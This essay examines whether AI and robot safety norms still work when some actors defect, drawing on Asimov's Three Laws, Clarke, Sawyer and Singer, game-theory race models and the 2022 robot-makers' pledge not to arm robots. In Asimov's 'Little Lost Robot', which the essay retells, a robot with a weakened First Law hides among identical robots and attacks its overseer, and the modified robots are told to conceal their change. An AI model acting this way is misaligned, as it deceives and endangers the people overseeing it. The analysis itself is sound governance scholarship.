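# Robot and AI safety rules when some actors will not follow them

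## The Three Laws of Robotics and the objection that they bind only the willing

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules of conduct for machines. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov formulated them in 1940 together with his editor, John W. Campbell, and subjected nearly all of his fictional robots to them. Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, a story about two engineers in trouble on Mercury, first gave all three together. The wording shifts a little from story to story; in substance they are:

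1. A robot may not injure a human being and may not, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm.
2. A robot must obey the orders that human beings give it, except where such orders would conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, so far as this conflicts with neither of the other two.

People who discuss the ethics of real robots often return to the Three Laws, which are a convenient example of a safety norm. A safety norm is a shared rule meant to keep AI systems or robots from causing harm, and it can be a pledge, a company policy, a standard, a law or a treaty. It protects people only from machines whose makers, owners and operators apply it, and some of them will not. Defection, a term from game theory, means not following a norm that others follow or expect one to follow; it implies no malice. How useful a norm remains once some actors defect depends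 on who they are and how everyone else responds. Asimov's stories are a good place to begin because they contain both an unusually strict scheme against defection and a case in which it fails.

### How Asimov kept every robot inside the laws

In the stories the laws are part of the hardware. An engineer in *Runaround* calls them the rules "built most deeply into a robot's positronic brain", the positronic brain being Asimov's imaginary computer. Each law sets up a potential in the brain, and the strongest potential decides what the robot does. When a robot approaches danger, the Third Law sets up a potential to turn back, but an order to go on normally sets up a stronger one under the Second Law, so the robot continues. In the robot in *Runaround*, the two potentials balance. The manufacturer had strengthened the Third Law in this model to protect its investment, since the robot was as expensive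 as a battleship, and the engineer had given his order casually. The robot therefore circles the danger at the distance where the potentials are equal. It cannot ignore either law, but the strength of each law is evidently a setting that the manufacturer can change.

Building the Laws into robots does not settle who builds the robots. Asimov (1950), in *I, Robot*, a collection of the early stories, deals with this mostly in passing, through the business arrangements of the fictional U.S. Robot & Mechanical Men Corporation. In the story "Evidence", a politician who wants to prove that a rival is a robot in disguise discusses these arrangements with the company's retired research director. The company is the only maker of positronic robots in the Solar System. It leases its robots rather than selling them, so it remains their owner and is responsible for whatever they do. The government supervises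 the brains as tightly as it can, and when a robot wears out, the company reuses or destroys the brain. Strict rules limit the use of robots on inhabited worlds. The information technologist Roger Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part study of the stories for *IEEE Computer*, notes that leasing also lets the company withdraw old models, with whatever faults they have, after 25 years at most.

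The Three Laws are universal in Asimov's stories because of a monopoly, a form of contract and imaginary physics, not because of how they are worded. One company makes all the robots, so no competitor can offer a cheaper or more obliging one without the laws. The company leases its robots, so no private owner is free to open one and rewire it. Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, adds that nobody can construct a positronic brain without the laws, so a secret workshop could not produce a working robot. Actual robotics has many makers in many countries, most of them sell what they make, and no known principle of engineering stops a machine without safety rules from running.

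The company also has a motive for keeping to the laws. Much of the public in the stories fears robots, and a maker that lost the public's trust would lose its market. *Runaround* mentions an earlier generation of robots, built when Earth seemed likely to ban them. Their makers tried to sell the idea of safety by building in slavish obedience and not letting a robot walk about without a human rider on its shoulders, but this did not help them.

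### A secret order for a weaker First Law

In "Little Lost Robot", another story in Asimov's collection, government officials get around all of this by weakening the First Law. Researchers developing an interstellar drive on an asteroid base are briefly exposed to gamma radiation at levels harmless to people. The robots keep rushing in to drag them out, and the radiation destroys the robots' positronic brains. Ordering the robots to stay away fails because obedience ranks below human safety. Rather than do without robots, the general in charge, Kallner, has a few robots built with only half of the First Law. They may not harm a human being, but they don't have to prevent harm from other causes.

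The company gives way because the government offers it a fortune and threatens it with antirobot legislation. In return, the government promises to take only twelve such robots, use them only at the base, and destroy them once the drive is perfected. To hide the modification, the factory leaves the serial numbers off every robot of the model, ships the modified ones among normal ones, and instructs them never to reveal the change to anyone unauthorized. Calvin learns of it only when the base calls for help. She tells the company's mathematician, Peter Bogert, that she would have resigned, and he replies that it would have made no difference.

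An exasperated physicist tells one of the modified robots to go lose itself, and it hides among sixty-two outwardly identical robots on a visiting cargo ship. The missing serial numbers, a precaution against the public, keep the officials from identifying it. Calvin proposes destroying all sixty-three. Bogert objects to the cost, thirty thousand dollars apiece, and thinks the danger slight because the robot still may not hurt anyone. Calvin replies that a modified robot could drop a weight over a man's head without breaking its law if it knew it was quick enough to snatch the weight away. Once it had let go, its shortened First Law would allow it to do nothing while the weight fell on him. The robot is eventually identified and tries to attack Calvin, and her colleagues destroy it with gamma rays.

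Calvin's claim that no brain can exist without the laws seems to clash with this plot, but Bogert explains that removing the First Law would make a brain completely unstable, while weakening it lowers the stability but leaves it, he thinks, within a safe margin. A customer with a practical complaint, such as Kallner, would also ask for a weaker law rather than none. He does not want anyone hurt, and his complaint about the robots is fair.

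The norm survived the government's breach. Ordinary robots everywhere else kept the whole First Law, and the modified ones had worked for nine months without injuring anybody. But the story weakens confidence in the safeguards. The government, not a pirate manufacturer, orders the breach. Its supervision should have prevented one, and by Kallner's own account it had been defending robots to a hostile public on the ground that their First Law was unbreakable. A monopoly under state supervision is a strong arrangement as long as the state wants the rule kept. When it does not, the monopoly makes the breach easier, because the state has only one company to pressure.

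### Clarke's additional laws

Clarke reads the stories as a thought experiment in engineering and asks what else would be necessary to apply the laws to actual machines. He begins with an audit of every robot. Somebody would have to prevent, detect and deal with faulty programming and later tampering, deliberate or accidental, and he takes the lost robot as evidence that a partial version of the laws is dangerous. He also includes familiar methods of computer sabotage, such as trapdoors and Trojan horses. In another Asimov story, "The Machine That Won the War", there is no saboteur, but the managers of a wartime computer each lose faith in its data and adjust its workings by intuition without telling the others.

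People would most want to audit complex military systems that have to work in hostile surroundings, but Clarke considers it impossible to devise effective compliance tests for them. He also notes Asimov's warning that the task gets harder once robots design and build other robots. An audit also covers only the robots that somebody submits to it. For the rest, Clarke concludes that it "would have to be illegal for human manufacturers" to create a robot outside the laws.

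Clarke then adds several laws to the robots' own code that the stories seem to take for granted, including a duty to carry out programmed tasks. Two of the additions bear on defection. One, the Meta-Law, forbids a robot to act at all unless its actions are subject to the Laws of Robotics. Clarke derives it from Asimov's claim, in his first robot story, that a robot would become inoperable long before enough could go wrong to alter its First Law. The original laws do not cover a robot in which they have failed. To fill that gap, a high-order controller would have to detect any potential for noncompliance and then report it or immobilize the machine. Clarke suspects that this would strain the technology and perhaps logic, and he concludes that nobody can fully automate a robot's good behaviour, which depends on design and maintenance by someone outside the machine.

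The Procreation Law forbids a robot to take any part in designing or making another robot unless the new one will be subject to the laws. Without it, a robot that obeyed all the other laws could work on an assembly line for lawless robots, so long as it foresaw no injury to anyone in particular. That is a large gap in an economy where robots do most of the manufacturing. Under the Procreation Law, no law-abiding robot could help a builder make lawless ones.

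Neither the Meta-Law nor the Procreation Law binds a human builder who ignores it. A builder who leaves out the three laws also leaves out the Meta-Law, so the resulting robot has no controller to shut it down. The Procreation Law restrains only law-abiding robots, so a builder can get around it by employing people or using robots he has already made without it. Somebody would still have to choose to install any further law, such as one requiring robots to report lawless robots.

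Only the prohibition in Clarke's scheme applies to the human builder, and it is an ordinary statute that needs inspectors, courts, penalties and a legislature willing to pass it. Clarke expects that legislatures in many hundreds of jurisdictions would have to devise enforcement procedures for any mature standards in this field. He wants the law to settle in advance who is liable for harm, so that everyone involved takes due care. In Asimov's stories, liability is easy to assign because the manufacturer owns nearly every robot. In most real legal systems, Clarke finds large uncertainties, gaps in protection, high costs and long delays.

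### Customers who do not want the laws

Clarke concludes that nobody can reliably constrain robots by devising and applying a set of rules. Most of his reasons would apply even if every builder were willing. The laws rest on words such as "human" and "harm" that no one has precisely defined, they can deadlock, as they do for the circling robot on Mercury, and they require robots to estimate probabilities, which even people do badly. Others have complained that the laws are impossible to program. Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, quotes Rodney Brooks of the robot company iRobot, who said that his robots did not follow Asimov's laws because he could not build the laws into them, and the roboticist Daniel Wilson, who asked how anyone could program a rule written in English.

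All of these are difficulties for people who are trying to comply, and research may reduce them. Wilson's difficulty has already shrunk, since developers now routinely give language models rules in plain English. The models follow these rules much of the time, but not reliably enough for the rules to be called laws.

The objection that the laws bind only the willing would remain even if an engineer produced a perfect First Law that was precise, consistent, cheap and ready to install, because somebody would still have to install it. Two writers argue that the people who pay for robots would decline to install it.

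In *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*, the novelist Robert J. Sawyer (1991) observes that machine intelligence is arriving by small degrees, so there is no single moment when a person could impose constraints on all of it. Nobody put safeguards into Eliza, an early program that imitated a psychiatrist. If Eliza was too primitive to need them, Sawyer asks, who decides which later programs do? He also argues that developing AI is a business, and "businesses are notoriously uninterested in fundamental safeguards". He cites the tobacco, car and nuclear power industries, which did not call for safeguards at the outset, resisted the ones that outsiders imposed, and never accepted an absolute ban on harming people. The military funds a great deal of AI and robotics research, and in his account it wants ways to harm the people who "happen to be on 'the other side'".

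His industrial examples are good evidence that firms do not adopt costly safeguards voluntarily, but they do little to show that firms can escape mandatory ones. A state that wants a rule can often make a reluctant company follow it. Carmakers fought safety rules and now build to them, and nuclear operators work under licence. The military example is harder to answer because the reluctant party is the state itself.

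P. W. Singer, a political scientist then at the Brookings Institution, argues that the most important reason nobody has applied the laws is what people use robots for. He considers it a lesser problem that the laws are fiction and that nobody can program them. His main example is military. Armed forces put Hellfire missiles on Reaper drones to harm people. They also don't want their robots to obey just any human, and Singer asks whether he would want Osama bin Laden to be able to give orders to his robot. A main attraction of military robots is that commanders can send them to be destroyed, so an instinct for survival would defeat the purpose. Singer concludes that the armed forces are paying for the opposite of Asimov's laws.

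Of these three conflicts, only the one involving the First Law is hard to resolve. The Third Law already gives way to orders, so an Asimov robot would go to its destruction if a soldier told it to. An army could limit the Second Law to orders from authorized commanders without making anyone less safe. But the First Law would forbid a robot to injure an enemy soldier, and its clause about inaction would require the robot to protect him. If only one state's robots obeyed this law, they could fight the other side's robots but would have to protect its troops. Even a government that preferred a world of harmless robots would therefore hesitate to adopt the law first, a predicament that game theory describes exactly.

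Singer ends with two questions about the people behind the machines: where a young roboticist would find a code of ethics for what to build, and who should be allowed to use the robots. When he wrote, the US Department of Homeland Security was already flying six Predator drones along the border, and local police departments were looking into buying their own. Some robot makers have since pledged not to arm their products, which answers a small part of the first question but does little to answer the second.

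### Who can defect

Robots' builders and users are separate parties much more often in reality than in the stories, where the leases make one company both maker and owner. The builder, the user and the machine can each defect in a different way. The builder can leave a norm out, weaken it as U.S. Robots did, or keep the words and change what they mean. Singer recalls an Asimov story in which the robots recognize only the members of one group as human, so they commit genocide while following the laws. The owner, or whoever gives the orders, can misuse a machine whose builder did everything right. Clarke cites a murder in which a person tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve it, and neither robot knows that it is poisoning anyone. Inspecting robots at the factory would catch a careless builder but not this kind of misuse. Finally, the machine itself can break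 a norm that its builder and owner both wanted it to keep, as the lost robot did when it attacked Calvin, which even its weakened First Law forbade.

Actors also differ in what they have agreed to. A holdout never agreed to the norm. Singer's armed forces are holdouts, and are open about it. A secret violator agreed to the norm and breaks it while claiming to comply, as Kallner's government did. A withdrawer agreed to the norm and openly leaves it. Kallner's government would have been a withdrawer if it had announced that the asteroid base needed an exemption, and the public could then at least have argued with its reasons.

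A conditional complier follows the norm only as long as enough others do. Sawyer's businesses may well include many firms that would fit a safeguard if their competitors had to fit it too, but he does not consider this possibility. The omission matters because a conditional complier that has stopped complying can look much like a holdout, yet assurance that its rivals will comply may be enough to bring it back. The same assurance will not sway a holdout that wants armed robots for their own sake.

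### What it would mean to assume cooperation

Sawyer and Singer both say, in effect, that no one can assume cooperation with a rule like the First Law. Whether they are right depends on what exactly is being assumed.

One assumption behind the Three Laws is that everybody will comply, which is false. Not everyone complies even in Asimov's fiction, where one company has a monopoly on robots and the physics of robot brains favors the Laws. A norm that needs universal compliance is unreliable wherever a single breach can cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

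A weaker assumption is that enough actors will comply. How many are enough depends on the payoffs, which differ with the kind of harm. A worker beside a factory robot with a sound First Law is safe from that robot whatever other manufacturers do, and each additional robot with the law makes somebody safer. Soldiers get no such protection from the restraint of their own side's robots, so the answer for factory robots will not carry over to weapons.

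The remaining assumption is that somebody can secure compliance, even from the unwilling. This requires verification (checking by inspection, records or technical means that actors do what they agreed to do) and sanctions (penalties for breaking the norm). Asimov's leases and supervised factories rest on this assumption, as do Clarke's audits and prohibition and present-day proposals to build rules into computer chips. None of these relies on builders' goodwill, so pointing out that builders lack it does not refute them. They do rely on an enforcer who wants the rule kept. It is easy to imagine a government enforcing rules for household robots or factory arms, since it gains little from dangerous ones and can fine their makers. Weapons are harder, because the government that would have to enforce the First Law is also the customer asking for robots without it.

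## How many defectors a safety rule can survive

A government that wants all robots to be harmless may still refuse to be the only one with harmless robots. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when that refusal makes sense and when a credible promise from the other side would end it.

Suppose two companies, A and B, are developing similar AI systems. Each can either play safe, by testing its system thoroughly and releasing it late, or rush. In the table, the first number is what an outcome is worth to A and the second is what it is worth to B.

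| | B plays safe | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A plays safe | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A rushes | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B plays safe, A gets 4 by playing safe too and 3 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and nothing by playing safe. A therefore does best by matching B. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone.

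Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B plays safe. Playing safe is then worth 4p to A on average, and rushing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so A does better by playing safe only if p is above 2/3. A company that thinks its rival is 60% likely to play safe will rush. If the rival thinks the same, both get 2, although both wanted 4 and could have had it. This is a coordination failure, in which everyone ends up worse off than they could have been together because no one could count on the others.

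Now suppose that the first company to reach the market keeps most of the customers, so that rushing alone is worth 5.

| | B plays safe | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A plays safe | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A rushes | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A and B each do better by rushing, whatever the other does, though both still prefer 4 each to 2 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The calculation that gave 2/3 for the first table now gives a p above 2, which is impossible for a probability. Persuading A that B is careful reduces A's gain from rushing from 2 to 1, so A still does better by rushing.

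In the stag hunt, A needs assurance that B will be careful, which could come from an inspector's report or a public record of B's tests, and no fine is necessary. The conditional complier is a player in the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs, though perhaps by less than one would expect. A fine of 1.5 on anyone who rushes turns the second table into a stag hunt in which A needs to believe there is at least a 50% chance that B will be careful. A fine above 2 makes safety the better choice for A whatever B does.

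In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) write the same inequality for any payoffs and use it to identify five factors that make cooperation more likely: greater confidence that the other side will cooperate, a higher value for mutual cooperation, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from defecting alone, and a lower value for mutual defection. They note that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. Companies that face each other repeatedly can also retaliate, which lowers the gain from defecting today and can make a prisoner's dilemma behave more like a stag hunt.

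People disagree about which table fits AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper written with AI assistance, argues that AI development is a many-player version of the second table and harder to govern than nuclear weapons. It cites the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years while diplomats discussed restraint. But two armies at war are about the most likely place to find a prisoner's dilemma, so they are weak evidence about companies that sell to the public and are subject to courts. Askell and colleagues leave open whether an AI race will produce a collective action problem at all, and how bad it would be.

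### How the players' efforts combine

With more than two players, the damage one defector does depends on how everyone's efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set out three possibilities, which Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* explains with city walls. If a single wall's strength depends on the combined work of all the builders, it is a total-effort problem. If the wall varies in height and the enemy climbs over the lowest stretch, it is a weakest-link problem. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, it is a best-shot problem.

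AI safety has examples of each. Preventing deaths from self-driving cars depends on total effort, because every careful manufacturer prevents some deaths whatever the others do. If five companies each held a copy of an AI model that could help people build biological weapons, they would face a weakest-link problem. A thief needs only one copy, so the company with the worst security would determine the risk for everybody. A reliable test for hidden dangerous behaviour would be a best-shot good, because once one laboratory has found and published it, the rest can use it. A single defector adds its own accidents in the first example, makes the other companies' security nearly useless in the second, and may make no difference in the third.

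Hirshleifer shows that people's tendency to contribute too little is considerably milder under the weakest-link rule than under the total-effort rule, and worse under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found strong experimental support for these predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. When the lowest contribution counts, nobody can rely on the others to make up for slacking. A builder who slacks on a shared wall also leaves his own house less protected. Hirshleifer thinks this explains why people so often behave unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing his duty.

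This is reassuring only if everyone wants the wall. In Varian's version of the weakest-link problem, each participant does best by matching the other's effort, up to the level he would want for himself, so the common level cannot exceed what the least motivated participant wants. Adding identical participants does not lower reliability. If their costs differ, however, reliability falls as the group grows, because each newcomer may have the highest cost of taking care. When reliability depends on total effort instead, it rises as the group grows, because a newcomer may have the lowest cost.

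By this reasoning, a holdout that puts no value on safety would lead the other companies to employ no guards either, since the guards would protect nothing. Real companies would keep some guards, if only to protect their trade secrets.

The two problems also need different liability rules. When safety depends on total effort, Varian finds it is enough to make the participant who can prevent failure most cheaply pay for the others' losses. When it depends on the weakest link, such strict liability does not generally work, and he recommends a negligence rule. A court sets a standard of due care, and anyone who falls below it pays if the system fails. Participants also learn from the standard how much care to expect of each other, which is the assurance that players in a stag hunt lack.

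### The arithmetic of universal compliance

If twenty companies each independently comply with a safety norm with probability 0.95, the probability that all of them comply is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. On average only one company defects, yet a norm that needs all twenty fails almost two times out of three. For all twenty to comply 95% of the time, each company would have to be about 99.7% reliable. If the norm could survive three defectors, 95% reliability would be enough, because at least seventeen of the twenty would comply about 98% of the time.

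Companies that watch each other do not decide independently whether to comply. A shared inspector may keep them all compliant, and companies that comply only if others do may all stop after the first defection. Complete compliance and complete collapse are then both more likely than multiplying the companies' individual probabilities would suggest.

A defector need not be greedy or careless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can act alone in a way that affects everyone, such as by publishing a dangerous discovery, and will do so if they judge that it would do more good than harm. Suppose the act is harmful and each member has a probability p of mistakenly thinking it good. The probability that at least one of N members goes ahead is 1 −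 (1 − p)^N, the same formula used for the twenty companies.

In Bostrom and colleagues' main numerical example, the true value of the step is −1 and the members' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person has about a 16% chance of making the mistake. The chance that at least one person makes it rises to about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty. They call this the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic member decides for everyone, however sensible the average opinion is. In one of their illustrations, twenty nations are able to cool the planet by releasing aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth does it anyway.

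The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when a plan needs everyone's agreement. A treaty that takes effect only once all signatories have ratified it gives each a veto, and the most pessimistic one may use it. Negotiators who insist on universal ratification because they fear defectors can end up with no treaty.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They can share their evidence, hold a vote, or require a higher estimate before acting. In one worked example, a person who would act alone on any estimate above 0 should wait for an estimate above 0.54 if one other person could also act, and above 1 if three others could. A precedent for the collective approach is the 1974 agreement among American microbiologists to suspend research on recombinant DNA until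 they could discuss its dangers together. The moratorium held until their conference at Asilomar in February 1975.

An obvious objection to the principle of conformity is that it would have silenced some valuable dissenters. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures, and that a wider electorate might have voted for the leak. I don't think this fully answers the objection, but the principle still has a narrower use, which is to reduce defection by people who mean well and are willing to defer. Bostrom and colleagues also imagine a nation that wants to vote on a project but intends to go ahead whatever the result. The principle could perhaps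 deny that nation a vote, but it could not stop the project.

### A race in which every team cuts safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The model has no safety rule for teams to break. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

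They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Take the case in which no team knows any team's capability, even its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning, rather than letting an equally careful rival win, is worth se. On the other side, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that event it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain εse/µ equals the loss ε/n when

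s = µ/(en).

This holds as long as µ is smaller than en. If µ is larger, every team chooses complete safety. A large µ means that skill matters much more than haste, so teams have little reason to cut corners. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and five choose s = 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity to e = 0.5 removes the risk for two teams but only lowers it to 60% for five.

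Their formulas for better-informed teams give higher risks. The table shows the probability of disaster for µ = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

A team takes risks to catch up if it knows it is weak, or to stay ahead if it sees a rival close behind. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that it would be better if no team knew how capable any team was, including itself.

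The warning concerns information about rivals' capabilities, not about whether they are taking the precautions they promised, so it is not an argument against inspections. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might agree to leave the equilibrium when it is especially dangerous, but they note that secrecy could make the necessary trust harder to build. An inspector who checks a company's safety tests may also learn how good its system is, so an inspection regime should report little more than whether the company passed.

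Suppose two teams in the model, with µ = 1 and e = 1, agree on complete safety, and one secretly cuts its safety level to about 0.82, the level that maximizes its expected payoff. Its chance of winning rises from one half to two thirds, and its expected payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.54. The risk of disaster rises from zero to 12%. This is still far below the 50% the teams would face without any restraint, so the honest team's compliance still protects people. If the honest team finds out and can respond only by cutting its own safety, its best reply is a level of about 0.70. The cheating team then goes lower, and the two gradually approach 0.5. In this case, detecting the cheating without penalizing it would only speed up the decline.

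The model leaves out customers, courts and regulators, and it assumes the race ends for good when somebody wins. Askell and colleagues consider the case for such an endpoint speculative. AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Being first is then worth less, so companies have less reason to cut corners. A perpetual race can still be dangerous when several companies are close together, which is the situation Askell and colleagues mainly have in mind.

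### Players who copy whoever does well

Working out an equilibrium takes more calculation than most organizations do. Evolutionary game theory instead assumes that players follow simple strategies, compare results, and tend to copy whoever is doing better. The modeller watches which strategies spread.

LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, apply this to ethical guidelines for AI research. In their simulations, 100 researchers work in groups of up to twenty. A researcher who follows the guidelines gives up part of his endowment. If the share of compliers in a group reaches a threshold, the group is safe. Otherwise, every member risks losing some of what he has, whether or not he complied.

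A defector always does better than a complier in the same group, since he avoids the cost of complying. Complying can still be worthwhile if it might bring the group up to the threshold. For example, a group of ten might need five compliers, with a cost of 0.1 for complying and an expected loss of 0.5 if the group fails. A member then gains 0.4 by complying if he would be the fifth complier, and loses 0.1 if his choice doesn't change the outcome. Complying is worthwhile only if he thinks there is more than a 20% chance that his choice will decide the outcome.

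That chance shrinks as groups grow, which is why LaCroix and Mohseni find that small groups sustain cooperation better. Cooperation is also easier to sustain when it requires little sacrifice, when the threshold is low, and when people strongly believe that failure would be bad. Universal cooperation is rarely the only stable outcome. A much more useful finding is that a norm with a threshold below 100% can keep succeeding indefinitely with a stable mix of compliers and defectors. But the same norm may have a second stable state in which everyone defects, and the population may spend most of its time there.

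Based on these results, they advise the drafters of guidelines to ask for little at first and to work through small, decentralized groups. This makes sense when the harm stays within the group, as it does in their model. A laboratory can protect its own staff by agreeing on safe procedures for a dangerous robot, but even a small and harmonious laboratory cannot protect them from a dangerous model that a careless laboratory elsewhere releases. They also assume that everyone who says they will cooperate does so, which leaves out secret violators.

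The Anh Han and others have built a series of models that follow the race round by round. In *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), players choose in each round between a safe step, which costs money, and an unsafe one, which is faster by a factor s. (Here s stands for speed, whereas Armstrong and colleagues use it for safety.) The winner takes a large prize, but unsafe steps carry a risk of disaster. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are conditionally safe, which means they begin with a safe step and then copy their opponent's previous step.

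Conditional safety works well in a long race, even with poor monitoring, because reciprocity has time to take effect and the final prize matters less than the gains along the way. It fails in a short race because the conditional player is already behind by the time it sees its opponent's first unsafe step. If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast, the players would be better off collectively if they were safe whenever the risk of disaster is above 33%, but imitation leads them to safety only above 78%. At a risk of 75%, always-unsafe players made up 81% of the population in the long run. Races with more players widen the range of risks where this happens, because they are more likely to include at least one always-unsafe player, who then wins.

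Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, add a step before the race in which two players can agree to be safe. If a player agrees and then cheats, the other player or an outside institution can punish the cheater, which slows it down. As in contract law, a player that never agreed cannot be punished, even if it acts unsafely.

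At low risk, every unsafe player becomes a holdout, which Han and colleagues regard as the right result. In the middle range, where safety needs support, players who commit and punish cheats prevail instead. They play safe only with a partner who has also committed. They rush against a holdout, so the holdout never races a slow, careful opponent. Cheats largely disappear if punishment harms them much more than it harms the punisher. If it harms both equally, some cheats remain. Punishment by an institution gives similar results.

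So a safety norm can discipline holdouts without punishing them, by denying them the benefit of other people's restraint. It is doubtful how far this applies to real companies, because the model pairs players off, and a company cannot build a careful system for its race against one rival and a careless one for its race against another. If it rushes in response to a single holdout, its partners also lose the benefit of its restraint. Han and colleagues report similar levels of safety in a variant where willing players stay safe even without an agreement, but they leave commitments among many players to later work. Their punishments also depend on seeing that a player was unsafe in the previous round, so a violator who can hide this until a short race ends will escape them.

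My more serious reservation is that both models leave harm to bystanders out of what counts as a good outcome. In a disaster, the reckless developer loses only its winnings, so a one-in-four risk of disaster can count as worth taking, and a rule against it as over-regulation. This may be right for a product that fails harmlessly, but if a system could injure people who have no share in the prize, safety must be worth enforcing over a wider range than the models give.

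### How law and reputation change the payoffs

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, but they do not all sell untested medicines. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote, think the likeliest explanation is that older industries bear more of the cost of their own failures. Regulators can ban a product or fine its maker, injured people can sue, and customers avoid companies with bad reputations, so a company gains less by rushing. Customers who pay more for safer products also make caution more rewarding, even for a company whose rivals are careless. Because legislatures and courts partly determine these payoffs, the same race may be a prisoner's dilemma in one country and a stag hunt in another.

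This is a good reply to anyone who treats the second table as unchangeable. It is a weaker reason to think that AI companies already face the first table, and Askell and colleagues do not claim that they do. Buyers can rarely judge how safe a complex AI system is, so they cannot reward careful companies, and many of the people a system harms never bought it. A company can lose no more than it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the worst catastrophes. National regulation may drive companies abroad. If progress is very fast, a company may gain a decisive lead before any court has heard a case, which makes the race more like a one-round game, where no one can retaliate later.

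The paper also acknowledges limits to its model. The tables allow only two choices, but real companies can be more or less careful. Some underinvest in safety because they fail to foresee the consequences, so they defect without deciding to. It may also be unclear whether a company has kept an agreement, particularly if the agreement is vague. A rival may then retaliate against a breach that never happened, or overlook a real one.

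Companies that would all gain from a safety norm have some reason to build one themselves, and other industries have tried. The American chemical industry set up a programme called Responsible Care. Nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because the nuclear scheme, unlike Responsible Care, has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government body that can monitor the scheme and impose meaningful sanctions.

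## Robot makers that refuse to arm their machines

In October 2022, with no regulator behind them, six robotics companies and organizations published an open letter pledging not to arm their robots and asking the rest of the industry to do the same. Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the four-legged robot Spot, signed the letter with Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese manufacturer Unitree Robotics. At the time, videos were circulating of people who had bought such robots and mounted weapons on them. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) printed the letter in full.

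### What the signatories promised

The signatories firmly promise not to arm their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for advanced robotics, and not to support anyone else in doing so. They make weaker promises to review what customers intend to do with a robot "when possible" and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk. They do not explain when a review is possible, or what they will do about a customer who passes the review and then mounts a gun on the robot.

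The signatories also do not define a weapon, so it is unclear whether a tear gas launcher would count. They promise nothing about robots designed for combat from the start, since these are not general-purpose. Open Robotics gives its main product, a set of software tools called the Robot Operating System, to anyone who wants it, so it cannot review most of its users.

The signatories add that they are "not taking issue with existing technologies" that nations and their agencies use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. Read strictly, the promise still bars a signatory from arming a robot for an army, because it makes no exception for any customer. The added statement avoids a dispute with governments over the armed drones those governments already fly, and signatories can still sell unarmed robots to soldiers.

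Nobody checks whether the signatories keep the pledge. They appointed no inspector, did not promise to report on the customers they turned away, and agreed on no penalty, not even expulsion. People would notice if a signatory displayed an armed robot at a trade fair, and its reputation would suffer. But a signatory that sold robots through a dealer without asking who the buyers were might escape notice, and could argue that reviewing the buyers had not been possible.

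### How armed robots appeared anyway

Ghost Robotics, an American maker of four-legged robots, never signed the pledge. Arms manufacturers had already fitted guns to its machines. Its chief executive, Jiren Parikh, told TechCrunch that the company did not know what its military customers did with the robots and would not dictate to them. He did limit sales to the United States and allied governments. Ghost Robotics therefore openly followed a different norm, about who may have the robots. The signatories had no way to pressure it. A company that sells to armies also has less to fear from a nervous public than one that hopes to put robots in homes.

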